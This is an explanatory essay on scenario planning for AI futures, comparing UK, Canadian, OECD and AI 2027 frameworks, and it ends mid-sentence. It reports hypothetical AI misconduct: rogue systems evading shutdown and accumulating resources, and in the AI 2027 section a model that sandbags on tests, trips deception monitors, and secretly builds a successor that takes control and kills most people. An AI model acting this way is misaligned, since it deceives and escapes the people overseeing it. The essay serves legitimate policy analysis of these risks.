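# Scenario frameworks for AI futures: stagnation, controlled success and loss of control

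## What a scenario framework is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario framework is a small set of contrasting accounts of the future that planners use side by side because they do not know which will come true. Governments, research institutes and AI safety groups now use such frameworks to plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the futures they describe fall into one of three branches. In *stagnation*, AI capabilities stop rising, or rise far more slowly, while existing systems continue to spread. In *controlled success*, AI becomes very capable and does what its human operators intend. In *loss of control*, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly.

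Each account within a branch is a scenario, an internally consistent description of one possible future, meant for planning rather than prediction. The level of detail varies widely. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies the method to AI risk, uses the term both for a year-by-year path with all its turning points and for a one-line premise about the form in which powerful AI arrives. The group divides scenario planning into exploring what could happen and then checking strategies against each possibility. This second task is the reason for having several scenarios, because a ministry that tests its employment policy against only one future doesn't learn how badly the policy would fail in another.

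### From nuclear war to oil

Most histories of scenario planning begin with Herman Kahn, who in 1947 joined RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force. He studied nuclear war, and Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* points out that generals could not draw on experience because nobody had yet fought the kind of war they expected. Kahn became famous in 1960 with *On Thermonuclear War*, which, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, treated nuclear strategy as an application of game theory. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank. OpAnalytics quotes a RAND account that also credits Olaf Helmer, and SRI's *Scenario planning* claims that SRI, a research institute, played an early part in adapting the technique for businesses.

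The oil company Shell took the method from Kahn fairly directly. In 1967 two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise he led at Hudson on the world up to the year 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the Shell scenario archives, describes the two worlds the exercise produced: a "standard" one of free trade and steady growth, and a "world of internal contradictions" with protectionism and government direction of industry. At the time, Shell planned with a computerised system that projected current trends about six years ahead.

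In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls an early attempt at Shell's French company. He crossed two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, and got four scenarios that nobody could use to make decisions. He concluded that they failed because they merely combined obvious uncertainties. He then studied the oil producers one at a time to find out what was already settled. He found that no producing country had both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend the revenue, so the countries with the most oil had little reason to pump as much as consumers wanted.

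In September 1972 his team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. One contained a disruption of oil supply, which the planners timed for 1975. In the other, there was enough oil, but one version required three extremely unlikely conditions, including that no war, accident or peak in demand would ever call for spare capacity. Managers who wanted to keep building refineries could now see what they would have to assume. The oil shock came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in the planners' scenario.

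This story made the method's reputation, but it deserves some skepticism. Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* traces the legend largely to his articles and to his follower Peter Schwartz, and argues that Shell also used the scenarios to influence how governments and the public thought about oil. One success, reported by the man responsible for it, is weak evidence that scenarios can predict events. It is better evidence that working through how an event could happen can prepare people for it, even if they get the date wrong.

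### Forecasts, goals and lists of risks

A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it will happen. Wack thought forecasts were usually right, because tomorrow mostly resembles today, and that this made them dangerous, since people come to rely on them and they fail at the turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for US output to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) repeated the complaint twenty years after Wack, when forecasters had far more computing power but still had limited success over long horizons.

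AI has also been hard to forecast. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress at the forecasting site Metaculus. One analysis found that the crowd did only slightly better than chance, though a second analysis, of other AI questions, was more favorable. In a later tournament on existential risk, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) debated the danger from AI for months, but their views did not converge. These results show that a government would be unwise to rely entirely on one forecast, though not that forecasting AI is hopeless.

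METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours' human work roughly half the time. Extending the trend in this measure to 2030 would produce a forecast. A scenario writer might instead suppose that progress slows after 2028 and ask what would then happen to jobs, cybersecurity and the balance between China and the United States. "Slow Burn", one of five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), makes that supposition.

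Bad scenarios are harder to catch than bad forecasts. A forecaster loses credit when the predicted event does not happen, but the writer of a scenario that does not happen can say that it was never a prediction. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise says that Shell's practice was never really about predicting the future, but that does not make bad scenarios easier to catch. Readers can still check whether a scenario's parts fit together and whether reading it would change a decision.

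A goal also differs from a scenario because it describes a future that somebody wants. "AI doubles the pace of medical research and everyone benefits" becomes a scenario only when its author explains how the world gets there and what else would then be true, including the unwelcome parts. A list of risks names what could go wrong one item at a time, without showing how the items are linked. Convergence Analysis cites such a list, by Hendrycks and colleagues, with the headings malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. In "Take-Off", the most dramatic of the UK scenarios, several of these risks interact. China is close behind the United States, so developers neglect safety and customers adopt systems in a hurry, and the systems, which have hidden goals, end up with significant control over critical infrastructure.

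The Government Office for Science published its scenarios in June 2026 for use across the UK government. It states that they are not predictions, carry no estimates of likelihood and assume no policy response from the UK government. It also states that they are not mutually exclusive, since the future may combine several of them or move from one to another.

The rule about policy is the least obvious of these and probably the most useful. If a scenario already included a British retraining scheme, a department could not use it to find out what such a scheme would achieve. A grim ending therefore doesn't show what would happen if the government acted, and the Office says that more positive futures are possible with the right intervention. The rule about likelihood stops readers from dismissing a future as improbable before they have thought about it, but scenarios don't have to follow this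 rule. Wack told Shell which family of scenarios he thought most likely, and by 1973 he had discarded the other. Even when scenarios leave out likelihoods, people tend to need them later. Convergence Analysis notes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody then has to judge which scenarios are more likely. On that view, scenarios help forecasters by showing them which questions are worth the effort.

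### Risk and deep uncertainty

The reluctance to give probabilities rests on a distinction between risk and uncertainty. Marchau and colleagues recount in a textbook chapter on decision-making that the economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921. Risk is the part of the unknown that one can calculate. For example, an insurer with records of thousands of house fires knows fairly well how many houses will burn next year, though not which ones.

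Where such knowledge exists, there is a standard way to decide. RAND's *A History of Thinking About the Future* calls it "predict-then-act". The planner lists the possible futures s₁ to sₙ, gives each a probability p, and works out how good the result u of an action a would be in each. The expected value of the action is then

EU(a) = p₁·u(a, s₁) + p₂·u(a, s₂) + … + pₙ·u(a, sₙ)

and the planner picks the action with the highest total. RAND grants that when its assumptions hold, this is the only logically consistent way to choose.

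These assumptions do not hold under deep uncertainty, which Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, defines as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely the alternative futures are or how actions lead to consequences. A planner then cannot fill in the p's in the formula and lacks most of what is needed for the u's. RAND argues that asking experts for the missing probabilities does not help much, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. The Government Office for Science also includes cases where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. In those cases the list s₁ to sₙ is incomplete, and a planner who divides 100% among its entries assigns no probability to any future missing from it.

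Sources disagree about whether scenarios help with deep uncertainty. The Office says they are valuable because they help policymakers through it. Marchau and colleagues are more critical. They sort uncertainty into levels, including one where the odds can be estimated, as when choosing a supermarket queue. At the next, the odds are unknown but only a few cases matter, as when keeping an umbrella in the car in case it rains. At deeper levels, there are a great many plausible futures or no known list of them. They say ordinary scenario planning suits the umbrella level, where a few futures cover the range. Where a few futures do not, it can do real damage, especially because scenario writers tend to stay close to business as usual. Marchau and colleagues are introducing a book about more elaborate methods and have a case to make, but their objection is sound. Five scenarios cannot cover an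 unknown range, though they can make a planner less attached to the one future he or she was expecting.

### Two questions and three branches

Three terms come up in nearly every AI scenario. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at those tasks. Alignment means that an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend.

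The three branches come from asking whether AI capabilities keep rising and whether people keep control of the systems. The Government Office for Science includes both questions among its six critical uncertainties (very important factors whose course is unknown), along with others such as adoption, jobs and cooperation between states. It makes sense to ask these two first because other questions depend on them. For example, people can choose how to share the gains from AI only while they are in control, and the size of those gains depends heavily on what the systems can do.

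Because the framework sorts futures by yes-or-no questions, every future falls into some branch, which partly avoids the problem of an incomplete list. But a branch can contain events that nobody has written down, and it can group very different worlds under one name. For example, a world in which a single company commands obedient superintelligent systems counts as controlled success, even if other people in that world object to it.

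Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations, but the usual scheme has three scenarios because it merges the two in which capabilities stall, on the reasoning that weaker systems are easier to contain. This is a simplification, because in "Open Frontier", another of the UK scenarios, rogue systems still have serious consequences even though progress slows after 2028. A stall also doesn't mean that AI is weak in absolute terms. Even in the Office's slowest futures, AI writes nearly all software code by 2030.

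The answers also interact. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a person who might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and might prefer alignment to be easy, but who might want AGI sooner if alignment did turn out to be easy. Each answer needs a date, because a world that stagnates until 2030 may not stay in that scenario afterwards. The Office's outlook to 2040 for "Slow Burn" includes a sudden breakthrough that institutions are unprepared for.

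### Changing the branch and coping with it

Some measures affect which scenario occurs, and others help people cope with whichever one does. For a town on a river, an upstream reservoir makes a flood less likely, while raised houses and an evacuation plan reduce the harm if one happens. In AI policy, research that makes alignment more reliable is like the reservoir, and income support for workers who lose their jobs to AI is like the raised houses.

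Wack used a flood as an example of an event that is already settled. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. After the rain has fallen, people can only cope with the flood. His other example was the Filipino householder who builds a strong roof because typhoons are certain to come, even though nobody knows when.

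The kind of measure open to a planner also depends on who the planner is. A town far downstream may have no say over a reservoir and have to take the river's behaviour as given. Similarly, Marchau and colleagues note that European Commission policy is an outside force for most decision-makers but a choice for the Commission. An AI developer can decide how to train a model and when to release it, while the education ministry of a small country mostly has to cope with what arrives. Shell tried both to influence events and to prepare for them. It warned the governments of the big oil-consuming countries about the coming disruption, but concluded from the talks that they would react only after the fact, and was left to prepare itself.

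Suppose a flood would cost the town £100 million and has a 5% chance of happening in any year, an expected loss of £5 million a year. A reservoir that cuts the chance to 1% would save £4 million a year, and raising houses to halve the damage would save £2.5 million. Together they would save £4.5 million, less than their separate savings combined, because raised houses prevent less damage once floods are rare. The town can calculate this because it has flood records. For AI, the probabilities are harder to estimate. Analysts can still use a scenario without probabilities to judge whether income support would help under mass unemployment, because they can assume the unemployment. They cannot use it to work out how far a given alignment programme lowers the chance of losing control, so anyone who argues for the programme on those grounds needs a forecast.

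## How a few branches are chosen from thousands of combinations

Scenario writers usually begin with a list of uncertainties and a few possible values for each. Suppose they name ten, such as the pace of AI progress, the price of computing power and relations between the United States and China, and allow five values for each. The number of possible futures is then

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

A committee working day and night would need more than eighteen years to spend one minute on each of these combinations. Nobody can plan with a list that long, so every framework keeps only a handful.

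Keeping only the most likely combination would not help much. If each of the ten uncertainties had one value with a 60% chance of coming true, and the uncertainties were independent, the chance of all ten values coming true would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real uncertainties affect each other, which makes some combinations more likely than this and others less likely, but any single combination is still unlikely. A scenario is useful only if it represents many similar futures that call for similar preparations. Any framework therefore needs checking for futures that none of its scenarios represents.

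### Thirty cells in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people came, among them security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how they built the scenarios from three uncertainties. One was how capable AI would be in 2030, for which they drew five paths:

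- **Stall:** AI is barely more capable than today.
- **Plateau:** AI is somewhat more capable, but progress has slowed considerably.
- **Fast:** AI is much more capable and heading towards AGI.
- **Accelerating:** AI has reached AGI.
- **Exponential:** AI has reached superintelligence.

The others were whether people can reliably control the systems (yes or no) and how many developers are at the frontier (many, a few led by the United States and China, or one). This makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, and they kept five.

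Their stated rules account for most of the reduction. They treated plateau and fast as interchangeable because people living through a plateau could not be sure that a breakthrough wouldn't end it. That left four paths and 24 cells. They skipped the accelerating path, leaving 18 cells, because they expect superintelligence to follow soon after developers can run many copies of a human-expert-level system at higher speed. For the stall and the merged plateau-fast path, they kept only the versions in which people control AI, which left 12 cells. They reasoned that weaker systems seem easier to control, and that people adopt controllable systems more widely, which creates more opportunities for misuse and more dependence on AI.

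The last step in narrowing the scenarios depends on the number of developers, which the rules do not mention. In the stall ("AI Stall") and the merged path ("Precarious Precipice"), many companies in many countries develop AI. Controlled superintelligence is split into two scenarios, "Hypercompetition" with two or more owners and "Hyperpower" with one, because rival owners might go to war while a single owner might become a tyrant. Uncontrolled superintelligence has only one scenario, "Rogue ASI" (artificial superintelligence), because the authors think the consequences for humanity would be much the same with one such system or several.

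They also preferred extreme scenarios, which they consider more challenging and more neglected, so the five are closer to a list of overlooked dangers than to a sample of likely futures. The authors call the assumption behind AI Stall "highly unrealistic" and included it to mark the lower bound. They also consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, at least if superintelligence arrives soon, so they don't expect three of their five scenarios. Two scenarios have controlled superintelligence and one has rogue superintelligence, so a reader who took the number of scenarios as a rough guide to the odds would wrongly conclude that the authors think control is more likely.

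Cass-Beggs and da Mota left many other uncertainties out of the grid, including how fast people adopt AI, progress in robotics, and wars or pandemics, and they invite readers to vary these themselves. The grid also doesn't distinguish companies from governments, but some scenarios have separate versions depending on who controls the AI systems, which makes a large difference to what planners should do. Hypercompetition has one version with five company-owned systems and another with two state-owned ones, and Hyperpower has American, Chinese and jointly governed versions.

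### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science quickly built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit that November. More than 70 experts contributed, according to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The office grouped 27 initial uncertainties under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. It then turned each heading into an axis between two extremes, such as "lower capability" and "higher capability".

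Grouping the 27 uncertainties under five headings narrowed the choice far more than any later step. With two values each, 27 uncertainties would make 2²⁷, or 134,217,728, combinations, whereas five headings make 32. But each heading ties together things that can vary separately. The safety axis combined whether people can control AI, whether its decisions are biased and whether anyone can interpret how it works, so a perfectly obedient system that makes biased decisions has no clear place on it. GO-Science admits that two-ended axes are unrealistically binary, but says it needed them to reach a manageable number of combinations before putting the detail back.

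The office used *morphological analysis* and a related exercise called impact mapping to get from 32 to 13. In morphological analysis, analysts compare every value of one uncertainty with every value of each other uncertainty, and discard any combination that contains an incompatible pair. For ten uncertainties with five values each, they make 1,125 comparisons (45 pairs of uncertainties, with 25 pairings of values for each) instead of examining nearly ten million whole futures.

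Five two-ended axes require only 40 comparisons, and each one can greatly affect the result. If the experts decide that self-improving AGI cannot exist in a world that uses little AI, that one judgement removes eight of the 32 combinations, whatever they contain about safety, ownership or geopolitics. Four such judgements can reduce 32 to 13. The methodology chapter doesn't list the pairs the experts ruled out, so readers cannot check whether they agree.

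The experts then voted on the 13 candidates, and GO-Science kept five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". That standard is sensible for a stress test, which checks how one policy would perform in each scenario, but it is unrelated to how likely the scenarios are. There are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13, and another panel could well have chosen a different five.

The office had already decided to leave out largely benign or favourable scenarios. Most of the experts it spoke to thought that good outcomes would need government action, which the scenarios exclude. The five troubled scenarios are therefore not evidence that AI will probably cause trouble.

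### The 2026 update

For its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science separated job losses from adoption, which gave it six axes. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The office does not describe a new round of elimination and voting to narrow these down. It rewrote the old scenarios, merged two of them into "Take-Off" and added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities. So the 2026 scenarios still derive largely from the 32 combinations of 2023.

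| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A 5 for security means AI systems act as intended and stay under human control, though some malicious use remains. A 5 for labour displacement means AI mostly replaces workers and creates few new roles. The scores are rough. For example, Slow Burn gets a 3 for distribution in its narrative but a 2 in the annex listing changes since 2023.

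The scores are also relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI that is substantially better than today's. The UK set therefore has no counterpart to the Canadian AI Stall scenario, where systems in 2030 are only slightly more capable than in 2026. The office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies could find new uses for existing systems even without radical improvements.

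Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that this assumes more capable AI is more reliable, so people trust it and use it more. It adds that laws, habits or limited access could still keep powerful AI from being widely used. None of the scenarios covers that future, though a hospital regulator might well want to examine it.

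The office also had trouble keeping government action out of its scenarios. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes countries have agreed on international safety standards. The United Kingdom is one of the Five Eyes, so the scenario seems to assume some of the British policy it is supposed to help test.

### One axis, two endings, or a survey

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, avoids most of these combinations by varying only capability. Its *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (February 2026) uses expert insight and a trial version of the OECD's AI Capability Indicators to outline four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress. With a single axis, there are no incompatible pairs to find, and later measurements of AI systems can show which scenario the world is closest to. But because the framework has no axis for control, it puts rapid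 progress with obedient AI and rapid progress with rogue AI in the same scenario, though they would require very different government responses. Adding a yes-or-no question about control would turn the four scenarios into eight.

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, tells five stories and gives each two endings. This covers more outcomes without making readers learn a new background for each one, and it draws attention to the point where the two paths diverge. But both endings of a story depend on the same background, so the ten endings still miss any world that the five backgrounds leave out.

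Kilian, Ventura and Bailey took a different approach earlier, in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (2023), by surveying specialists from the public and private sectors about the likelihood and impact of different conditions in AI's future. A survey draws on the judgement of more people than a drafting team and shows where they disagree. It also includes likelihoods, which the UK office leaves out, but these have all the weaknesses of expert probabilities. The ratings also don't show whether the highest-rated conditions could exist together. A group might give high ratings to both strict international control of AI and a fierce arms race, because its members expect one or the other. Somebody still has to check the combinations and choose which stories to write.

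### Where the scenarios fall

The table below sorts each framework's scenarios into the three branches.

| Framework | Stagnation | Controlled success | Loss of control | No single branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian workshop, 2025 | AI Stall | Hypercompetition; Hyperpower | Rogue ASI | Precarious Precipice |
| UK set, 2023 | AI Disappoints | none | none | AI Disrupts the Workforce; AI Wild West; Unpredictable Advanced AI; Advanced AI on a Knife Edge |
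| UK set, 2026 | Slow Burn; Open Frontier | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy | Take-Off | none |
| OECD scenarios, 2026 | the stalled end of the range | none | none | the faster scenarios, where control is open |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | – | – | – | ten endings, to be sorted one by one |

Precarious Precipice fits none of the branches, by design. In this scenario, AI has advanced rapidly but lacks a few abilities it would need for AGI, and experts disagree about whether progress is slowing down or about to speed up. The scenario is better understood as a stage before the branches, from which the world could still enter any of them.

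The 2023 UK set fits the three branches worst, with four of its five scenarios in the last column. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, technology firms control capable but narrow systems. In AI Wild West, many actors have moderately capable systems. Unpredictable Advanced AI involves accidents and misuse, but people may still be able to regain control. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, one system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it fully, so people don't know whether they control it. The set is as much about who owns AI and how people use it as about whether anyone controls it, and the three branches hide many of those differences.

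Even in the tidy row for 2026, some scenarios fit their categories imperfectly. Open Frontier is under stagnation even though it has rogue systems. Transformation Economy is under controlled success because AI mostly does what its operators intend. But people in that scenario override AI less and less often, which could end in gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as decisions and work pass to AI.

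### Superhuman AI that obeys

The UK set has no scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and does what its operators want. AI that capable appears only in Take-Off, where it is misaligned.

The 2023 set came somewhat closer to combining high capability with high safety. Advanced AI on a Knife Edge scored 4 for safety, although it also raised the possibility of misalignment. When the Government Office for Science merged it with Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 1 for safety, it gave the combined scenario a 1, saying this reflected the main themes more accurately. The office also believes that security measures typically lag behind improvements in capability, which makes high scores on both less plausible.

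That may be true, but it is a weak reason to leave the combination out of a stress test, because the office assigns no likelihoods and wants its scenarios to challenge policymakers' assumptions. Take-Off also changes too many things at once. AI becomes superhuman, resists control and replaces a great many workers, while states race for military advantage. Suppose the Treasury tests an income support scheme against this scenario and the scheme fails. Officials can't tell whether mass unemployment alone broke it, or whether it would have survived if the AI had stayed under control. A scenario with the same capability score and a security score of 4 would help them separate the effects of unemployment from those of losing control of AI.

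The old rule against favourable scenarios wouldn't justify the omission either, because superhuman AI under control need not be favourable. In Hyperpower, whoever owns the only superintelligence may use it to subdue everyone else, perhaps permanently. The UK set does cover concentrated wealth in Transformation Economy, but AI in that scenario is only as good as the average person on most cognitive tasks. The set doesn't show what a British government could do if a foreign company owned an obedient system that was better than every expert the government employed.

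The Canadian authors, by contrast, kept controlled superintelligence as a scenario even though they doubt that it will happen. They explain that some companies and policymakers are aiming for it, so somebody should work out the implications. They also wanted to make explicit that current efforts to build superintelligence can go well only if control is possible, and to show which dangers would remain even if it is.

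The choice improved the recommendations. Hyperpower leads Cass-Beggs and da Mota to recommend checks and balances within companies and governments, so that no faction can seize the system. They even suggest placing it under an organisation that includes rival military powers, each able to retaliate if another tries to take over. Studying Rogue ASI would not lead to this advice, because who owns the system makes little difference in that scenario.

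One argument against giving two of five scenarios to an outcome the authors consider highly unlikely is that readers may conclude that control is normal and that the main problem is who has it. To prevent this, the authors write "counter to expectations" into both stories and explain their doubts in footnotes, though busy officials often skip footnotes. Still, the British omission seems more serious, because a missing scenario leaves planners' work untested against that outcome, while an unnecessary one takes up some of their time and may mislead them about the odds.

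### What the Canadian rules remove

The rule that skips AGI is the most debatable. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030 and automates a large part of AI research, but shortages of computing power and good data make further gains harder. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect the world to pass through this stage almost immediately. The disagreement is about whether automated research speeds up AI progress more than shortages slow it down. If the shortages have the larger effect for even five years, governments will spend those years with AI that can do most remote office work but isn't superintelligent. Precarious Precipice would prepare them for some of the job losses, but not for AI with the abilities its scenario leaves out.

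The workshop participants who discussed AI Stall worried about monopolies and about companies powerful enough to undermine national laws, even though many companies catch up in that scenario and prices fall. They were bringing back a combination that the selection had removed, in which progress stalls and there is a single developer. Dropping it had looked harmless because competitors have time to catch up when progress stops.

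The rule that keeps only controllable versions of weaker AI is also doubtful. It rests partly on the claim that weaker systems are easier to control, which may be true on average. But Precarious Precipice includes the possibility that people might lose control of some agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps). In the UK's Open Frontier, where AI is weaker still, rogue systems accumulate resources and evade shutdown. A planner who relied on the Canadian set would mainly consider loss of control over superintelligence, when it is probably too late to do anything. An emergency plan has the best chance of working against weaker systems.

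A more surprising omission is a scenario in which governments follow the authors' own advice. The authors recommend that nobody anywhere develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. The result would be a plateau imposed by policy, which they describe only in two footnotes to Precarious Precipice. They say it could be highly prosperous and much less precarious than a natural plateau, but challenging to maintain. A government that wanted to follow the recommendation would need to know how inspectors would find secret projects, how long the agreement could last and which countries would have most reason to leave it. Writing a scenario would have forced the authors to address those questions together.

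### Users select again

Planners often narrow a set of scenarios further when they use it. The UK Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for the health and care system and kept three: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. According to the Government Office for Science's case study, the department took advanced AI as given because it thought the strategic question was how Britain would deploy and govern such systems and capture their value.

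This is a reasonable way to focus a project, but it removes the whole stagnation branch. The department could not use the three remaining scenarios to see what would happen if hospitals reorganised their work around AI that then failed to improve as expected. All three also score 4 or 5 for adoption, so the department will not test its plans against a future in which AI could do the work but patients refuse to accept it, unless it adds such a case. The office warns that public trust could be one of the most important factors in whether people adopt AI.

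## Detailed storylines and whether scenarios improve judgement

A grid of uncertainties can describe where the world might be in 2030, but not how it would get there. Another way to build scenarios is to write one story month by month and split it at a decision. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds superintelligence. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

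Unlike the UK government's scenarios, AI 2027 was meant to predict accurately. When it was published in April 2025, its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

### How the story reaches its decision

The plot depends on a feedback loop in which OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. The speedup is expressed as a multiplier, where 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

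| Date in the story | System | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of the research, with some human guidance | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms every human at AI research | 50 |

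Better algorithms account for only about half of normal progress, and the rest comes from more computing power. A multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress therefore makes overall progress about (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times as fast as normal, which the scenario gives as about 5. Bottlenecks also limit the multiplier itself. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, all working at 30 times human speed, yet its research goes only four times faster. If bottlenecks are tighter than the scenario assumes, the later steps would take longer.

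AI 2027 dates each step by estimating how long people would need without AI and then adjusting for the speed-up. If a step would take people five years and AI made the work 20 times faster, it would take three months. The dates are therefore very sensitive to the estimated speed-ups, and AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and by September the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at tasks and rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. The evidence for this is ambiguous. Copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment research when testers add random noise to them, as if the system had been holding back. Monitoring tools flag thoughts about deception, but they also raise false alarms. In October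 someone leaks a memo about the problem to the New York Times. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### The two endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's quick fixes don't work, and Agent-4 designs a successor that secretly serves Agent-4's interests. The successor gives such good advice that the government keeps granting it more autonomy, and after December 2027 people have no plausible chance of regaining control. The United States and China build AI-run armies, then agree in 2029 to replace their AIs with a jointly designed system, which is really a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 the joint system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

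In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so only two members have to change their minds. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Researchers question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. They build a weaker system that reasons in readable English and use it to develop aligned successors. The president also forces five rival companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence that appears obedient, and the story later treats it as aligned. Most people end up safe and prosperous, but 10 to 20 executives and officials control the AI.

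The race ending falls under loss of control, and the slowdown ending falls under controlled success. Neither covers stagnation, so a planner who read only this story would have no reason to prepare for it.

The endings also differ in more than the vote. The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. In that second ending, researchers find a training method that produces aligned AI within about three months of the vote. If they had failed, OpenBrain would have lost its lead by slowing down and still had no system it could trust. Comparing the endings therefore doesn't show how much a vote to slow down would help.

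The two endings of AI 2027 show how similar the two worlds could look to the people living in them, which a grid would probably miss. In both, new medicines arrive every week, the public welcomes a treaty with China, and AI manages the loss of jobs so well that workers are happy to be replaced. By then AI has written much of the evidence that AI is safe. An official who waited for visible harm would act too late in the race ending, so useful signposts (observable signs of which branch the world is entering) have to appear earlier. One is whether AI systems still reason in text that people can read. AI 2027 expects them to stop by about April 2027, and says that its story would be considerably more hopeful if they didn't.

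### Grading the first year

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that progress on numerical measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October, a figure the scenario had companies reaching in June.

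The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a more flattering mean of 75% and median of 84%. Results also depend on the baseline. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the graders' own April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

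At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The story places it in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication, and the slower pace stretches those intervals to about 32 and 51 months. The authors also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

One of the weaker results was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a later comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to the team changing its mind about the size of the speed-up, and said its figure for February 2026 was a best guess. The grader also put revenue even further ahead of the prediction than it had been at the time of the grading. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the team published in August, gives this speed-up more weight in the forecasts than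 either revenue or the length of coding tasks. The team has reasons for this but concedes that task length is easier to measure, so its dates now depend most on a quantity it has to estimate.

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, covering the following five years, that correctly anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning, $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, lists some of the misses. The 2021 scenario expected the export controls in 2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. The rise it expected in AI propaganda didn't happen. This is a good record over five years, and it makes the near-term parts of *AI 2027* more credible.

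It does much less for the endings. The authors themselves say that their forecast up to 2026 is much better grounded than what follows, because it mostly extends existing trends. The grades also can't help anyone choose between the two endings. By Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change relative odds,

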